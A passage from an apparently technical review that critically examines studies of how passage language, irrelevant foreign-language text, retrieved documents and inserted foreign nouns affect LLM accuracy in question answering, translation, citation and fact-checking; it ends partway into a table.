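1. Use the logit lens to get each layer's probabilities for the next token, and from these the probability P(l,v) that layer l uses language v.
2. Measure how much the token probabilities change from each layer to the next with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(l) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), where p and q are the probabilities of token x at layers l and l+1. It is zero if nothing changes.
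3. For each language v, average these changes over the steps into layers where some other language leads, giving each step the weight w(l) = P(l,v) + P(l+1,v).
4. Take the lowest of the three averages.

In symbols, with both sums running only over steps where v does not lead at layer l+1:

Score(v) = Σ w(l)·KL(l) / Σ w(l)

LLC Score = the minimum of Score(v) over English, Japanese and Chinese

A low score means high consistency, and the language with the lowest score counts as the latent language. The table shows an invented example with four layers.

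| Layer | English | Japanese | Chinese | KL to next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | |

For English, the steps into layers 3 and 4 count because Japanese leads there. Their weights are 0.9 and 0.5, so the score is (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)/1.4 = 0.36. For Japanese, only the step into layer 2 counts, and the score is 0.10. The score for Chinese is 0.23. The LLC Score is therefore 0.10, and the latent language is Japanese.

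That is a sensible result, but Chinese gets a better score than English despite never rising above 10%. The average includes all the calm steps for a language that never leads, but leaves them out for one that leads early. The latent-language labels therefore need some caution. LLM-jp gets the label Chinese in several settings, including one where it translates Japanese into English after an English passage. A model with so little Chinese in its training data seems unlikely to work in Chinese there. The shared characters may also have confused the language-identification program.

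The formula is also undefined when one language leads in every layer, because no step counts for it and the score is 0/0. The team presumably sets this to zero, which would explain why Qwen has an LLC Score of 0.00 in most of its translation results.

### Why the team rejected their hypothesis

The team expected models to answer more accurately when their latent language stayed consistent. If so, accuracy should fall as the LLC Score rises, with a correlation r close to −1. The team calculated r separately for each combination of model, question type and passage language, using the five passage lengths as data points.

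With five points, r must be beyond about ±0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Of the 47 correlations across the two tasks, 12 reach that level, one only just; chance would produce two or three. In ten other settings, r is undefined because a score never varied. Eight of the 12 significant correlations are negative, as the team predicted, but four are positive, all from Gemma. Even the negative ones are hard to interpret because passage length also varies, and a longer passage could lower accuracy and raise the LLC Score without either affecting the other.

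Accuracy can fall sharply while the latent language hardly changes, which is clearer from individual settings than from the correlations. On English questions after English passages, Gemma's accuracy fell from 0.29 to 0.12 as the passages grew, while its LLC Score was 0.02 at every length. The correlation of 0.98 in that setting rests on differences in the score's third decimal place. LLM-jp's accuracy on Japanese questions fell to 0.04 after the longest English passages, though its latent language was Japanese throughout.

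The team draws the slightly different conclusion that a consistent latent language is not always necessary for good performance. Consistency sometimes falls without a drop in accuracy. When Qwen translated Chinese into English after Japanese passages, its LLC Score rose from 0.00 with the shortest passages to 0.09 with the longest, indicating less consistency, while its accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.54. The team suggests that models convert their internal representations into the target language near the final layers, so the language of the earlier layers matters less. This is plausible, but the experiment changes only the prompt, and a proper test would need to change the hidden states.

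### Geo-culture scores

The LLC Score therefore explains little about which passages harm accuracy. The table shows accuracy on geo-culture questions by passage language. Each cell gives the score with the shortest passage and then the longest. The team reports no results for Chinese passages before Japanese questions, or Japanese passages before Chinese questions.

| Model and question language | English passage | Japanese passage | Chinese passage |
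|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp, English | 0.22 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.13 | 0.10 → 0.12 |
| LLM-jp, Japanese | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.27 → 0.24 | |
| LLM-jp, Chinese | 0.04 → 0.02 | | 0.07 → 0.02 |
| Qwen, English | 0.33 → 0.32 | 0.31 → 0.27 | 0.32 → 0.28 |
| Gemma, English | 0.29 → 0.12 | 0.31 → 0.19 | 0.31 → 0.23 |

On English questions, LLM-jp scores 0.22 after short English passages, 0.15 after Japanese ones and 0.10 after Chinese ones. A match between the passage's language and the question's can explain why Japanese passages do more harm than English ones. Familiarity with the passage's language can't, because LLM-jp saw slightly more Japanese than English in training. Familiarity could still explain why Chinese passages do more harm than Japanese ones, though that gap is only one point at three of the five lengths.

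The Japanese questions show the same pattern. LLM-jp scores 0.24 when the longest Japanese passages come before the question and 0.04 when the longest English ones do, a gap of 20 points, although it handles the two languages about equally well.

One possible reason is that an English passage, with its instruction to think like a native English speaker, makes LLM-jp answer in English. "Beijing" would then count as wrong where the expected answer is 北京. The matching effect would partly reflect the language of the answer, and the model might still know the fact. The team doesn't break down the wrong answers by language.

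A similar problem probably explains the scores missing from the table. On Japanese and Chinese questions, Qwen and Gemma never scored above 0.02, whatever the passage. Qwen can handle some Japanese, since it translated Japanese words into English with up to 85% accuracy. Swallow LLM, a Japanese project that builds and compares models, gives the 3-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 an average of 0.422 on Japanese tasks. Yet the instruction-tuned version of that size also scored 0.00 on the Japanese geo-culture questions. Swallow LLM also notes that some foreign models tend to reply in English to Japanese prompts. The worked examples can't have helped, since three of their four answers are in English. These near-zero scores are a floor effect, so they can't show which passages do more harm.

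On English questions, Gemma shows the opposite order from LLM-jp. Its score falls to 0.12 with the longest English passages, 0.19 with Japanese and 0.23 with Chinese. English is both the language of the question and the one Gemma knows best, so this result contradicts matching and the common expectation about familiarity. It fits the alternative that a model is less disturbed by text it reads poorly. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that Gemma follows the role instruction better in English and the instruction lowers the score. For Qwen, the passage language makes little difference, with averages over the five lengths between 0.28 and 0.30.

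### Translation scores

Translation is a better test, because Qwen and Gemma score well when the answer is in English. The table again shows the shortest passages and then the longest. It leaves out Qwen's translations from English, which never scored above 0.02.

| Model and direction | English passage | Japanese passage | Chinese passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp, Japanese to English | 0.81 → 0.61 | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.55 |
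| LLM-jp, Chinese to English | 0.80 → 0.49 | 0.81 → 0.60 | 0.71 → 0.57 |
| LLM-jp, English to Japanese | 0.70 → 0.62 | 0.73 → 0.37 | 0.62 → 0.55 |
| LLM-jp, English to Chinese | 0.37 → 0.27 | 0.33 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.17 |
| Qwen, Japanese to English | 0.75 → 0.67 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.79 → 0.69 |
| Qwen, Chinese to English | 0.68 → 0.75 | 0.46 → 0.54 | 0.85 → 0.74 |
| Gemma, Japanese to English | 0.80 → 0.68 | 0.78 → 0.59 | 0.80 → 0.47 |
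| Gemma, Chinese to English | 0.82 → 0.55 | 0.84 → 0.55 | 0.76 → 0.14 |
| Gemma, English to Japanese | 0.30 → 0.14 | 0.27 → 0.07 | 0.32 → 0.15 |
| Gemma, English to Chinese | 0.23 → 0.02 | 0.22 → 0.04 | 0.24 → 0.06 |

*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* concludes that passages in less familiar languages largely degrade translation, and some of its results support this. Japanese is Qwen's weakest language, and Japanese passages cut its Chinese-to-English score to around 0.5, far below the scores with Chinese passages. When LLM-jp translates Japanese into English, the longest Chinese passages harm the translation most.

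Other rows of the table contradict this. LLM-jp's English-to-Japanese translation score is 0.37 after the longest Japanese passages but 0.55 after the longest Chinese ones, even though the model has little ability in Chinese. Qwen's Japanese-to-English score doesn't fall as Japanese passages grow from 6,600 to 32,600 tokens, but it falls by eight points with English passages and ten with Chinese ones.

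Qwen and Gemma are both strongest in English, so the Japanese-to-English questions show whether they do better after passages in their strongest language or in the language of the question. Matching the question's language clearly mattered more for Qwen, which scored 0.84 after the longest Japanese passages and 0.67 after the longest English ones. Gemma did better after English, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.59 after Japanese.

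Translation also helps separate the effects of the question's language and the answer's language, which are the same in the geo-culture task. In all six translation directions with usable scores, LLM-jp and Qwen scored higher on average after a passage in the question's language than after one in the answer's language. English passages lower LLM-jp's Chinese-to-English score from 0.80 to 0.49, even though the answer should be in English. So the matching effect in these two models is probably not caused only by answering in the wrong language.

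### Familiarity or matching?

Averaging each setting's scores over its five passage lengths gives a rough tally for the two tasks together. Scores were lowest with passages in the least familiar language in six of 14 settings, compared with about five expected by chance. This count excludes LLM-jp's Japanese questions because the two passage languages are about equally familiar. Scores were highest with passages in the question's language in eight of 15 settings, again compared with about five expected by chance.

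| Model | Least familiar passage is worst | Matching passage is best |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp | 3 of 6 | 6 of 7 |
| Qwen | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemma | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Matching explains LLM-jp's results better than familiarity does, but it does not help explain Gemma's. Familiarity is not a good guide to either model. The tally does not account for the size of the gaps, and some are very small. For example, Qwen's two worst languages on English geo-culture questions are about one point apart.

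The team appears to have used one text per language, cut to different lengths, so the gaps in scores could reflect three particular texts. Sampling error is a smaller concern, because with 2,000 questions per setting, a gap of more than about three points is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. Gemma's results give some reason to suspect that the texts matter. Its Japanese-to-English score after Japanese passages is 0.76 when they fill 60% of the limit, 0.30 at 80% and 0.59 at 100%. Familiarity and matching are the same at all three lengths, so neither can explain the fall and partial recovery. Testing several passages in each language would show how much the text itself affects the scores.

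The team's conclusion that translation is the more sensitive task is also uncertain. LLM-jp's English-to-Japanese translation score fell 36 points between the shortest and longest Japanese passages, while its geo-culture scores fell by at most nine. But the geo-culture scores started much lower. On Japanese questions, they fell from 0.13 to 0.04, a loss of about 69%, compared with 49% for translation.

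### Larger versions of the same models

The team also tested a 7.2-billion-parameter LLM-jp and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, with passages up to 60% of the input limit. They describe the trends as similar to those of the smaller models. Each correlation uses only three passage lengths, so r would have to be beyond ±0.99 to be significant. The accuracy scores are therefore again the better evidence, and some of them change a lot.

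On Japanese questions with passages at 60%, the small LLM-jp scored 0.27 after Japanese passages and 0.13 after English ones. The larger model scored 0.29 and 0.27, so the penalty for a mismatch mostly disappeared. On English questions, however, the larger model still scored lower after mismatched passages, with 0.23 after English, 0.19 after Chinese and 0.17 after Japanese.

Unlike the smaller Qwen, the larger one did not do best when the passages matched the question's language. On English questions at the same length, it scored 0.20 after English passages, 0.29 after Chinese and 0.34 after Japanese. This is the reverse of the order that familiarity predicts and resembles Gemma's result. In translation into English, it scored between 0.83 and 0.89 in every setting. The smaller Qwen's worst score in translation into English was 0.33, on Chinese-to-English questions after Japanese passages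 at 60%, where the larger one scored 0.86. A ranking of harmful languages from a model with one or two billion parameters may therefore not hold even for a model twice the size.

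## Irrelevant sentences and retrieved documents in another language

The passages in the previous section included an instruction to play a role, so they were not purely irrelevant. In a simpler test, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put a single foreign-language sentence before an English question (*Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*). In English, the sentence reads, "Note: This text has no relation to the question. Please ignore it."

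### One sentence to ignore

The team tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024, on 500 questions from each of two English datasets. TriviaQA asks trivia questions with short answers, and the team told the models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know. TruthfulQA covers topics on which people often hold false beliefs, and in this study each question came with four options. Each question appeared in eight conditions: on its own, after a Spanish, Hindi or Chinese sentence, after one of those sentences repeated three times, and after a paragraph from the English Wikipedia. There were 40,000 evaluations in total.

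Every TriviaQA response counts as correct, wrong or an *abstention* (a response such as "I don't know"). The table gives percentages of the 500 questions.

| Model | Correct, clean → Hindi | Abstentions, clean → Hindi | Abstentions, English paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 → 22.8 | 6.6 → 6.2 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.0 → 35.8 | 7.2 → 10.6 | 42.4 |
| Phi-3 mini (Microsoft) | 40.4 → 38.4 | 8.2 → 24.8 | 53.8 |
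| Mistral 7B | 15.8 → 16.8 | 9.8 → 25.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.6 → 14.2 | 35.2 → 73.0 | 99.8 |

After the Hindi sentence, Llama 3.1 8B lost 29 points and used Devanagari, the Hindi script, in 58% of its responses. The other models each used Devanagari in at most 1.2% of their responses. Instead, they mostly abstained more often.

Marwah and colleagues call abstention the less severe failure, and that seems right for Phi-3. Its abstentions rose by 16.6 points, but 14.6 of those points came from answers that would have been wrong, so a user might even prefer the result. Qwen is different because, although it also gave fewer wrong answers, it lost nearly half of its correct ones, a drop of 12.4 points.

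The test has no English version of the short sentence, so it provides only weak evidence that Hindi caused the rise in abstentions. A note about unrelated text is unusual above a trivia question and might make a model more cautious in any language.

### Correct answers in the wrong script

Llama's 29-point loss is mostly a scoring error. Under exact-match scoring, if the answer is "Colombia" and the model writes कोलंबिया, the Hindi spelling, the response counts as wrong. Scored this way, Llama got 355 of the 500 questions (71%) wrong after the Hindi sentence.

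Marwah and colleagues then read the responses in Devanagari. In 148 cases, the model had answered correctly on the clean prompt and then switched script. Of these answers, 120 were still correct and 28 were real mistakes. The correction is simple:

355 − 120 = 235 wrong answers, and 235 / 500 = 0.470

The model gave 208 wrong answers on the clean prompts, a rate of 0.416. After correction, the Hindi sentence added 27 wrong answers, or 5.4 points, rather than the 29.4 points in the raw scores. The correction credits only questions that the model had answered correctly on the clean prompt, so it could miss a few other correct answers in Hindi.

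Whether कोलंबिया should count as correct depends on the purpose of the test. The answer shows that the model could interpret the question and give the right fact despite the Hindi sentence. But it is useless to someone who asked in English and can't read Devanagari. The best solution is to report two scores, one for correct answers in any language and one for only those in the language of the question.

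The script count cannot detect a switch to Spanish, which uses the same alphabet as English. A model that switched to Spanish would get credit for "Colombia", and its "Alemania" (Germany) would be scored as an ordinary error.

### Does the result rule out familiarity?

Marwah and colleagues conclude that the amount of training text in a language does not drive the effect. They reason that if it did, the Chinese sentence should do at least as much harm as the Hindi one, because Chinese usually has a larger share of training data. Instead, Llama 3.1 8B never used Chinese characters after the Chinese sentence, and its rate of wrong answers fell slightly, from 0.416 to 0.382.

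The usual hypothesis is that less familiar languages do more harm, and this reasoning tests the reverse. Hindi, the less familiar language, did more harm than Chinese, which fits the usual hypothesis and counts against the idea that better-known languages do more harm.

This result doesn't strongly support that expectation either. Meta officially supports Hindi in Llama 3.1 but not Chinese, so the model may be better trained in Hindi than in Chinese, even if the web has less Hindi text. Official support presumably involves training the model to answer Hindi speakers in Hindi, and one Hindi sentence might be enough to trigger that behavior. Official support can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B has the same support and tokenizer but used Devanagari in only 1.2% of its responses.

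Marwah and colleagues suggest that the larger Llama is more vulnerable because it writes Hindi more readily. A model that knew no Hindi could not make this mistake, so there is no reason to expect the harm from this type of failure to grow steadily as a model's familiarity with the language falls.

### The English paragraph and the multiple-choice questions

The models abstained most often when given the Wikipedia paragraph, which was in English, the language of the question and probably the one all five models handle best. Marwah and colleagues suggest that the models treated the task as reading comprehension and abstained when the paragraph didn't contain the answer. The paragraph was the same for every question and, unlike the foreign sentences, came with no instruction to ignore it.

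That difference probably matters more than length. Repeating the Hindi sentence three times barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's rate of wrong answers (0.704, against 0.710 for one sentence), though it raised Qwen's abstentions from 73% to 84%. Testing a Hindi paragraph of the same length would have shown whether language affects this kind of confusion.

For the multiple-choice questions, the team compared the probabilities that each model gave to the letters A, B, C and D instead of having it write an answer, so no model could abstain or answer in the wrong script. The team reports no significant drop after single sentences and describes accuracy as unaffected. But Phi-3's score rose from 65.2% to 77.0% after the Hindi sentence, far more than chance would explain.

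The team doesn't regard this as a real improvement, and a Hindi note about irrelevance is unlikely to have taught Phi-3 anything about common misconceptions. More likely, the foreign text made the model favor certain answer letters, which raises the score if those letters are correct more often. Llama 3.2 3B's score fell instead, from 55.4% to 45.4% after the repeated Chinese sentence. Asking each question several times with the options in a different order would show how much of either change comes from a preference for certain letters.

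### Distractors among retrieved documents

Adding retrieved documents to a prompt is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Useless documents are rarely marked as such and are usually on the right topic, which makes them harder to ignore. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) inserted extra documents between two that the model needed, and related documents lowered scores more than random ones did.

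In *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025) tested whether the language of such distractors affects accuracy. They gave four models a passage that contained the answer but was in a different language from the question. They then added three passages on the topic that did not contain the answer, either in the question's language or in other languages. The table shows average accuracy on MKQA, a set of factual questions in 24 languages. A correct answer in the wrong language counts as correct, which avoids the scoring error described above.

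| Model | No passage | Useful passage only | With distractors in the question's language | With distractors in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 41.4 | 71.1 | 47.0 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34.9 | 56.5 | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49.6 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.7 | 66.6 | 49.6 | 53.8 |

Distractors in the question's language lowered scores by 17.4 points on average, and distractors in other languages lowered them by 15.7. The team also ran the test with three useful passages and one distractor, and repeated both versions on multiple-choice questions from Global-MMLU, a benchmark of school and university exam questions in 42 languages. Overall, distractors in the question's language did more harm in 13 of 16 comparisons, by about one point on average. Three distractors can remove most of the benefit of the useful passage, and their language makes little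 difference.

On the multiple-choice questions, the three distractors lowered the score by only about three points. Qi and colleagues attribute this mainly to scoring, since a model that has to write its answer can be marked wrong for its wording alone. The distractors also had less of a gain to undo, because the useful passage had added only 7 points to the multiple-choice score, compared with 24 to the average MKQA score.

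The small extra harm from distractors in the question's language fits the matching explanation better than the familiarity explanation. The averages cover questions in many languages, including some, such as Khmer, that these models probably know poorly. So a distractor in the question's language is often in a less familiar language than the alternatives.

### The same change, with opposite effects

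Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, varied the language of both relevant and irrelevant documents in the same experiment. They paired each of 231 English questions with one relevant and one irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The model received the question, both passages and a finished sentence of the answer, and had to give the number of the passage that supported the sentence. The experiment covered six models and eight languages, using machine translations of the English passages.

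With both passages in English, the models cited the right one 89.8% of the time on average. This figure rose to 93.9% when the irrelevant passage was translated into another language, and fell to 86.2% when the relevant passage was translated instead.

A distractor in a foreign language raised accuracy in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and language and left it unchanged in the other. A relevant passage in a foreign language lowered accuracy in 41 of the 48, and four of the seven exceptions came from Llama 3.1 8B.

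Both effects make sense if models give less weight to text they process less easily. A document in a foreign language would then help less when relevant and distract less when irrelevant. The differences between the foreign languages weakly support this explanation. The models cited correctly 94.7% of the time when the irrelevant passage was in Bengali and 94.2% when it was in Swahili, which both have little text online, compared with 93.2% for Spanish and 93.3% for French. This order is the opposite of the common expectation, but with 231 questions, gaps of a point or so are too small to rank the languages.

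English distractors are not always the most misleading. When Ki and colleagues asked questions in other languages and kept the relevant passage in the question's language, English distractors misled the models about as much as distractors in that language. The models did worst when the relevant passage was in English and the distractor was in the question's language. So part of English's advantage in the main test comes from the questions being in English.

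### Documents the model needs

A model's familiarity with a language matters much more when the text is needed for the task. In their main experiment, Ki and colleagues took questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They used several relevant documents per question and translated only the one that supported the sentence. Citation accuracy fell by an average of 8 points when that document was in Spanish, 9 in French, 18 in Bengali and 24 in Swahili.

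The results for individual models are also consistent with this pattern. Aya 23 8B does not officially support Bengali or Swahili, and it lost 33 and 38 points in them, but no more than 18 in any other language. Gemma 3 27B supports both and lost only 8 and 12 points. Official support does not guarantee a small loss, though, since Qwen3 14B also supports Swahili and lost 28 points in it.

Some of this loss comes from competition with the English documents. Aya's accuracy on the Bengali document rose from 27.2% to 48.3% when the other documents were in Bengali too. That recovered nearly two-thirds of the drop from 60.0%, its accuracy when everything was in English.

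The loss can be much smaller when a model answers a question than when it chooses a citation. When Qi and colleagues supplied a single useful passage from MKQA, accuracy averaged 67.4% with the passage in the question's language and 64.8% with it in another, again counting answers in any language. There was almost no gap on the multiple-choice questions. But this is a mild test of unfamiliar languages, because the team drew the foreign passages at random from those that contained the answer, and most of these presumably came from languages with a large Wikipedia.

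Their models had more trouble answering in the right language, even when explicitly told to. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the same problem in tests with English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian documents. *MLAIRE* (2026) found that models answered non-English questions less accurately, and were less likely to answer in the question's language, when given an English passage instead of an equivalent one in that language. English is probably the most familiar language for most models, so unfamiliarity with the passage's language is an unlikely cause.

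Meng and colleagues tested models on questions that require two documents. One question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second gives her position, chief of protocol. The team translated the documents into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and scored answers by token overlap.

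Across four models, putting the first document in a different language from the question lowered the score by 0.8 points on average, while doing the same to the second lowered it by 8.5. The model needs both documents, and the languages were the same in both cases, so familiarity with the languages can't explain why the second drop was about ten times as large. The obvious difference is that the second document contains the answer, which the model has to produce in another language.

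The team had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 2,500 responses from Gemma 3 27B. The most common failures were factual errors and imprecise answers, but answers in the wrong language became more frequent when a question in Arabic, Chinese or Russian came with documents in another language.

### Evidence for fact-checking

The largest drops came from a task in which the answer depends entirely on the supplied text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave two small models a claim and a fact-checking article about it, after removing sentences that revealed the verdict. The models had to choose between "Supported", "Refuted", "Not Enough Evidence" and "Conflicting Evidence". The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on 190 claims in each language.

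| Language of the claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0 | 58.4 |
| German | 70.5 | 63.7 |
| Greek | 24.7 | 46.8 |
| Greek, machine-translated into English | 64.2 | 51.1 |
| Romanian | 17.9 | 34.2 |
| Romanian, machine-translated into English | 50.5 | 42.6 |

Llama's fall from 80.0% to 17.9% probably exaggerates the effect of familiarity. The claims differ between languages, so the Romanian set may be harder. The labels are also very uneven. In English, 181 of the 190 claims are "Refuted", so a model that gave this verdict every time would score 95%.

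Shah acknowledges that the scores largely reflect how often a model answers "Refuted". A model that reads Romanian badly might sensibly choose "Not Enough Evidence", which would usually count as wrong, so some of the drop may be abstention. The German figures are particularly hard to interpret because Shah describes counting only "Refuted" claims, of which German has 109, but Llama's 70.5% corresponds to 134 correct verdicts out of 190.

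Comparing the Romanian claims with their translations is fairer, because the claims are the same. Translation raised Llama's score by 33 points. Shah describes translating the claims but doesn't make clear whether the articles stayed in Romanian. If they did, the translated version was itself a mixed-language prompt, and Llama must have understood much more of the Romanian evidence than its original score suggests. If Shah translated the articles too, the gain shows how much easier the evidence was to use in English.

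Shah also damaged the articles in several ways. Changing important details in the most relevant English sentences cut Llama's score to 16.8%, slightly below its score on undamaged Romanian. Replacing sentences with random ones in the same language did the least harm. In German, replacing 40% of the targeted sentences lowered the score only from 70.5% to 66.8%. As in the retrieval results, models handled irrelevant text fairly well as long as enough of the information they needed remained.

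### Translating first

If a model struggles to use needed text because the language is unfamiliar, translation should help most in the languages it knows least. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No One Fits All* with questions from Global-MMLU. In one version, the question and the instructions were in the same language. In the other, English instructions told the model to translate the question into English and then solve it. The table shows accuracy without and then with translation.

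| Language | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4 → 86.0 | 79.5 → 78.5 |
| German | 84.6 → 85.5 | 79.7 → 76.9 |
| Hindi | 83.1 → 84.4 | 74.6 → 76.2 |
| Bengali | 79.9 → 83.0 | 69.8 → 72.9 |
| Korean | 36.1 → 84.8 | 60.5 → 76.5 |
| Swahili | 71.7 → 79.2 | 67.1 → 69.8 |
| Sinhala | 72.0 → 80.0 | 54.4 → 67.0 |
| Yoruba | 39.0 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 43.0 |

Except in Korean, the results are what we would expect from the models' familiarity with each language. Translation made little difference in Chinese and slightly lowered Llama's score in German, but it raised both models' scores in Yoruba by about 20 points. Without translation, Llama's Yoruba score was no better than guessing among four options. But translation doesn't reliably help even in low-resource languages. On a harder benchmark, it lowered Llama's Swahili score from 51.6% to 49.9%.

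The Korean result is strange, because Korean has far more text online than Sinhala or Yoruba. The fault was probably in the Korean instructions, which came from Google Translate. When Wu and colleagues left the question in its original language and put only the instructions in English, Korean accuracy rose from 36.7% to 86.6%, the same as with translation. The model could evidently read Korean questions, which makes it unlikely that the cause was, as Wu and colleagues suggest, a severe shortage of Korean in the training data.

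Excluding Korean, average accuracy was 79.7% with everything in the original language, 83.4% with English instructions and 83.7% with translation. In Yoruba, English instructions alone raised accuracy from 45.2% to 64.4%, slightly more than translation did. A prompt that mixed English with Yoruba therefore worked much better than one entirely in Yoruba, though the model may have translated the question for itself while it reasoned.

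Translating retrieved documents can also help. Ki and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write reports in answer to English questions, using documents found in Chinese, Persian and Russian. On a score that combines accurate citation with coverage of the key facts, the reports got 0.124 when everything was translated into English and between 0.065 and 0.096 when the documents in one of these languages were left untranslated. Translation helped with each language, though all of these scores are low.

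Bad translations can introduce new errors. *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (2025) proposes a partial safeguard for Korean questions. The system translates English documents into Korean and labels each translation with scores for meaning, grammar and fluency, which give the model some indication of how reliable it is. The paper also warns that an earlier method, which rewrites retrieved passages, can make irrelevant ones look relevant.

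In the citation test by Ki and colleagues, irrelevant passages misled the models less when they were not in English. Even a perfect translation into English would remove that advantage, so it makes sense to filter out irrelevant documents before translating the rest.

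## Foreign words inserted into English, and English words into other languages

In the retrieval tests, each document was in a single language, and a model could often manage without the ones it read badly. It is harder to manage without foreign words when they are inside the question. In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed and colleagues put foreign nouns into English questions and English nouns into foreign-language questions, which shows whether the direction of mixing matters.

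### Foreign nouns in English questions

The study used three multiple-choice tests. Belebele has questions about short passages, and MMLU has exam questions in many subjects. In XNLI, the model must decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced English nouns with Arabic, German, French or Chinese ones, under instructions to keep the English grammar and leave common expressions unchanged.

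The eight models include Mistral 7B, which is strong in French, and Allam 7B, which specialises in Arabic. The table gives each model's combined accuracy on the three tests, weighted by the number of questions in each.

| Model | Clean English | Arabic nouns | German nouns | French nouns | Chinese nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
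| Allam 7B | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Llama 8B | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Llama 70B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The drops range from 3 to 11 points and average 5.6. Llama 8B fell the most, from 0.59 to 0.48 with Arabic nouns. Guessing would score between 0.25 and 0.33 on these tests, so Llama 8B lost about a third or more of its lead over guessing. The two largest models never lost more than 4 points. Because the procedure is fixed, these figures estimate the typical harm rather than the worst case.

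Mohamed and colleagues report that the drops appeared in all three tests, but they chart the results for each test without printing most of the numbers. MMLU has by far the most questions, so the averages mostly reflect how models handle exam questions.

### Linguistic distance or familiarity?

The average drop was 6.9 points with Arabic nouns, 5.6 with German, 5.0 with French and 4.9 with Chinese. Mohamed and colleagues expected the drop to grow with linguistic distance, which would make it smallest for German and largest for Arabic and Chinese. Arabic did have the largest drop, but Chinese had the smallest, even though it shares neither an alphabet nor an ancestor with English.

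The models' scores on the same tests entirely in each language are a better guide to these losses. Every model's largest loss, or one tied for largest, was with the language in which it scored lowest. For six of the eight models, that language is Arabic, which is also far from English, so either the low scores or the distance could explain their losses. The other two, Allam and Llama 3B, scored lowest in German.

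Allam and Mistral make the most useful comparison because they are the same size and have nearly the same score in English. With Arabic nouns, Mistral lost 10 points and Allam lost 3. With German nouns, Mistral lost 5 and Allam lost 6. Familiarity with the languages can explain this reversal, but linguistic distance can't, because the questions and languages are the same for both models. When the tests were entirely in one language, Mistral scored 0.35 in Arabic and 0.50 in German, while Allam scored 0.51 in Arabic and 0.39 in German.

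Still, familiarity doesn't account for the whole loss. For each of the 32 combinations of model and language, take the gap between the model's English score and its score in the inserted language. This gap correlates with the drop at r = 0.77, and the best-fitting straight line, with everything in points, is roughly:

drop = 3.0 + 0.28 × gap

By this estimate, a model with a 20-point gap would lose between 8 and 9 points, but a model that did equally well in both languages would still lose about 3. Qwen 72B is nearly as good in German and French as in English, and it lost 3 points with German nouns and 4 with French ones.

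The line is only a rough summary. The 32 combinations come from eight models, and the gap and the drop both depend on the same English score, so an error in that score would shift both in the same direction. But the remaining 3 points fit Mohamed and colleagues' conclusion that unfamiliar words alone can't explain the damage.

All four inserted languages are also high-resource. A model can still be bad at such a language, as Mistral's Arabic score shows, but all four have more text online than, say, Toba Batak, one of the languages in the benchmark by Winata and colleagues. The 3-point estimate and the slope may both be wrong for a language like that.

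### Why random replacement was no worse

In another version of the tests, Mohamed and colleagues replaced about 20% of the words at random, ignoring grammar. Scores fell by an average of 5.0 points, slightly less than the 5.6 points for replacing nouns. They had expected random replacement to do more harm, since the result looks less like anything the models would have seen in training. It did less harm in 20 of the 32 combinations and more in only three. The biggest exception was Llama 3B, which lost 11 points with random German words and 7 with German nouns.

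Mohamed and colleagues infer that models have trouble with any disruption to an English sentence, whether or not it follows the rules of code-switching. That may be true, but replacing nouns and replacing random words differ in more than grammar. In the question "Who wrote the novel about the whale?", replacing the nouns affects "novel" and "whale", which identify the topic. Random replacement may instead affect "the" or "about", which a reader can usually guess from the rest of the sentence. So random replacement breaks more grammar but leaves more of the meaning in English, and the two effects could roughly cancel out.

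The share of replaced words probably differed too, because the noun version had no fixed percentage. The team also built the two versions differently, using a word aligner for the random version and having Claude rewrite the text for the noun version. A cleaner test would replace the same nouns in both versions and break the grammar in only one.

### English nouns in other languages

Mohamed and colleagues then reversed the experiment, replacing nouns in the Arabic, German, French and Chinese versions of the tests with English nouns. The table shows each model's accuracy before the replacement, with the change in points in brackets.

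| Model | Arabic | German | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
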